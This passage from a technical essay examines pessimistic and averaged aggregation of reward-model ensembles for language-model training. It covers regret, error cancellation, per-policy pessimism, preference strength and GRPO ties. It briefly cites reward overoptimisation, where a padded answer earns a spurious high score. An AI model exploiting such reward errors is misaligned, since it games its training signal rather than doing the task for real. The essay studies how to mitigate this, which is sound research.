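A second difficulty, which the ensemble minimum shares, concerns the differences between answers' scores. In the five-model example, B scores 0.4 higher than A under three models, the same under the fourth and 0.2 lower under the fifth. Choosing B therefore loses at most 0.2, while choosing A could lose 0.4. A developer who wants to minimise the largest possible regret chooses B, although the minimum of the raw scores favours A. Subtracting a reference answer's score first applies the caution to the difference, but the result then depends on the reference. The pessimist keeps whichever answer is the reference, because B's worst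 advantage over A is −0.2 and A's worst advantage over B is −0.4.

The probabilistic methods can also mishandle reward differences. Banerjee and colleagues state that their best policy is proportional to p_ref · exp(reward/(βσ²)). If two answers both score 1, with variances of 1 and 2, this formula favours the reliable one when β = 1. Subtracting 2 from both scores makes it favour the unreliable one. The full solution to their problem includes a constant ν in the exponent, exp((reward − ν)/(βσ²)), which absorbs any such shift. Their training procedure optimises the penalised reward directly, so the experiments don't depend on the shorter formula.

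Liu and colleagues similarly treat the errors on two answers as independent when testing which is better. But both estimates come from the same fitted reward model, so their errors can largely cancel in the difference, and the interval for that difference may be much too wide.

### Errors that cancel in a sum

Suppose an answer has a true reward of 0.7, and each reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1.

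| Number of models | Typical error of the mean | Average value of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.584 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.449 |

Adding reward models makes the mean score more accurate but pushes the minimum further below the true value. U_pes falls in the same way as the minimum if every model is fully plausible, so an answer's value would depend on how many models the developer had the compute to train. If all answers had equally noisy scores, their values would fall by similar amounts and the ranking would stay the same. The rule lowers the values of noisier answers more, as it is meant to, but how much more still depends on the number of models.

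*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises the argument for averaging reward models. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on the models' mean reward converges to the policy for the true reward if the models are unbiased, but to the policy for the biased reward if they share a bias. In the second case, adding models removes their disagreement but not their shared error, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

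Possibility theory can also let independent errors cancel, if they do so before the developer applies the criterion. Degrees of possibility from the training loss already work this way. The earlier comparison reduced a rival reward function's degree to 0.68. Ten like it would together reduce the degree to about 0.02 and raise the function's floor to 0.98. The developer takes the maximum and minimum only afterwards, when comparing reward functions whose degrees already reflect the data. On this approach, the developer should treat an ensemble as a way of finding plausible reward functions, not as a set of independent sources of evidence.

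### One choice or many

The axioms for the pessimistic criterion were easiest to defend for one-off decisions. Training looks like the opposite case, because a policy answers many prompts and developers judge it by its average reward.

Whether averaging removes the risk depends on how the errors are correlated across prompts. Suppose a policy gives B-type answers to 10,000 prompts, and each of the five models is equally likely to be right for each prompt, independently of the other prompts. The average reward will almost certainly be within 0.01 of 0.8, and rejecting B would lose 0.2 per prompt. Now suppose the same model is right for every prompt. The errors then don't average out, and if the fifth model is the right one, the average reward is 0.2 however many prompts there are.

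The objection therefore does not rule out pessimism about the reward function, as long as the developer applies it to the whole policy rather than to each answer separately. Suppose two reward functions are fully possible. Each gives the policy's answers a reward of 0.2 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, but the halves are swapped between the two functions. Taking the minimum over the two functions for each answer gives every answer 0.2. Averaging over the prompts first gives 0.6 under both functions, so the pessimistic value of the policy is 0.6.

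The ensemble experiments described above all used the lowest reward-model score for each answer. A developer could instead average each model's scores over a batch of prompts and then optimise the lowest average. This needs no extra reward models, though a small batch would give noisy averages. It also lets a very good answer to one user make up for a harmful answer to another. That is a reason to keep the minimum for each answer when a single bad answer could do serious damage, despite the loss in average quality.

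### Strength of preference

Bradley–Terry scores show how strong a preference is as well as its direction. A lead of 0.1 means that about 52% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. An ordinal rule uses only the direction, so training on the ranking alone would push the policy equally hard towards a trivial improvement and a decisive one.

But the strength of a preference does not measure the size of an improvement. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, so correcting one can produce a large lead, while correcting a serious factual error that few annotators notice produces a small one. The size of a lead is also least reliable on answers unlike the training data, where overoptimisation occurs. In Pan and colleagues' example, the spurious score of 20 distorted the whole group because the algorithm used the score's full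 magnitude. A scale of four grades would still have put the padded answer first, but only one grade above the next answer.

An intermediate option is to keep the numerical rewards where the data support them and limit them elsewhere. A cap on scores could be combined with either the lower expectation or Hahami and colleagues' formula, since both use the sizes of the rewards.

### Flat rewards and missing gradients

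The minimum of five scores depends on only one of them, so an optimiser that adjusts an answer by following the slope of the reward, as some image-generation methods do, gets information from one reward model at a time. It may also jump between models as their order changes. U_pes can even be flat, because once a floor determines its value, small changes in the rewards have no effect.

This matters less for language models because PPO and GRPO do not need the gradient of the reward. They sample complete answers and use each answer's reward to set how strongly to encourage it, so a minimum works as well as a mean. The minimum over time in possibilistic planning also causes no difficulty when the reward model scores only finished answers.

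Ties are a more serious problem for these algorithms. If the drowning effect gives every answer in a GRPO group the same pessimistic value, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A scale of only five or six levels would make this common. Lexicographic rules would break the ties but would not supply a reward to train on.

Hahami and colleagues' formula is a smoother alternative. Its slope with respect to each model's score is the weight that the adversary gives that model. For answer B with β = 0.25, the fifth model has a weight of 82%, the fourth about 7%, and each of the other three about 3%. Raising any model's score therefore raises the effective reward, and the lowest score still has the most influence. This smoothness depends on a numerical β and on equal probabilities for the five models, and an ordinal ranking can supply neither.
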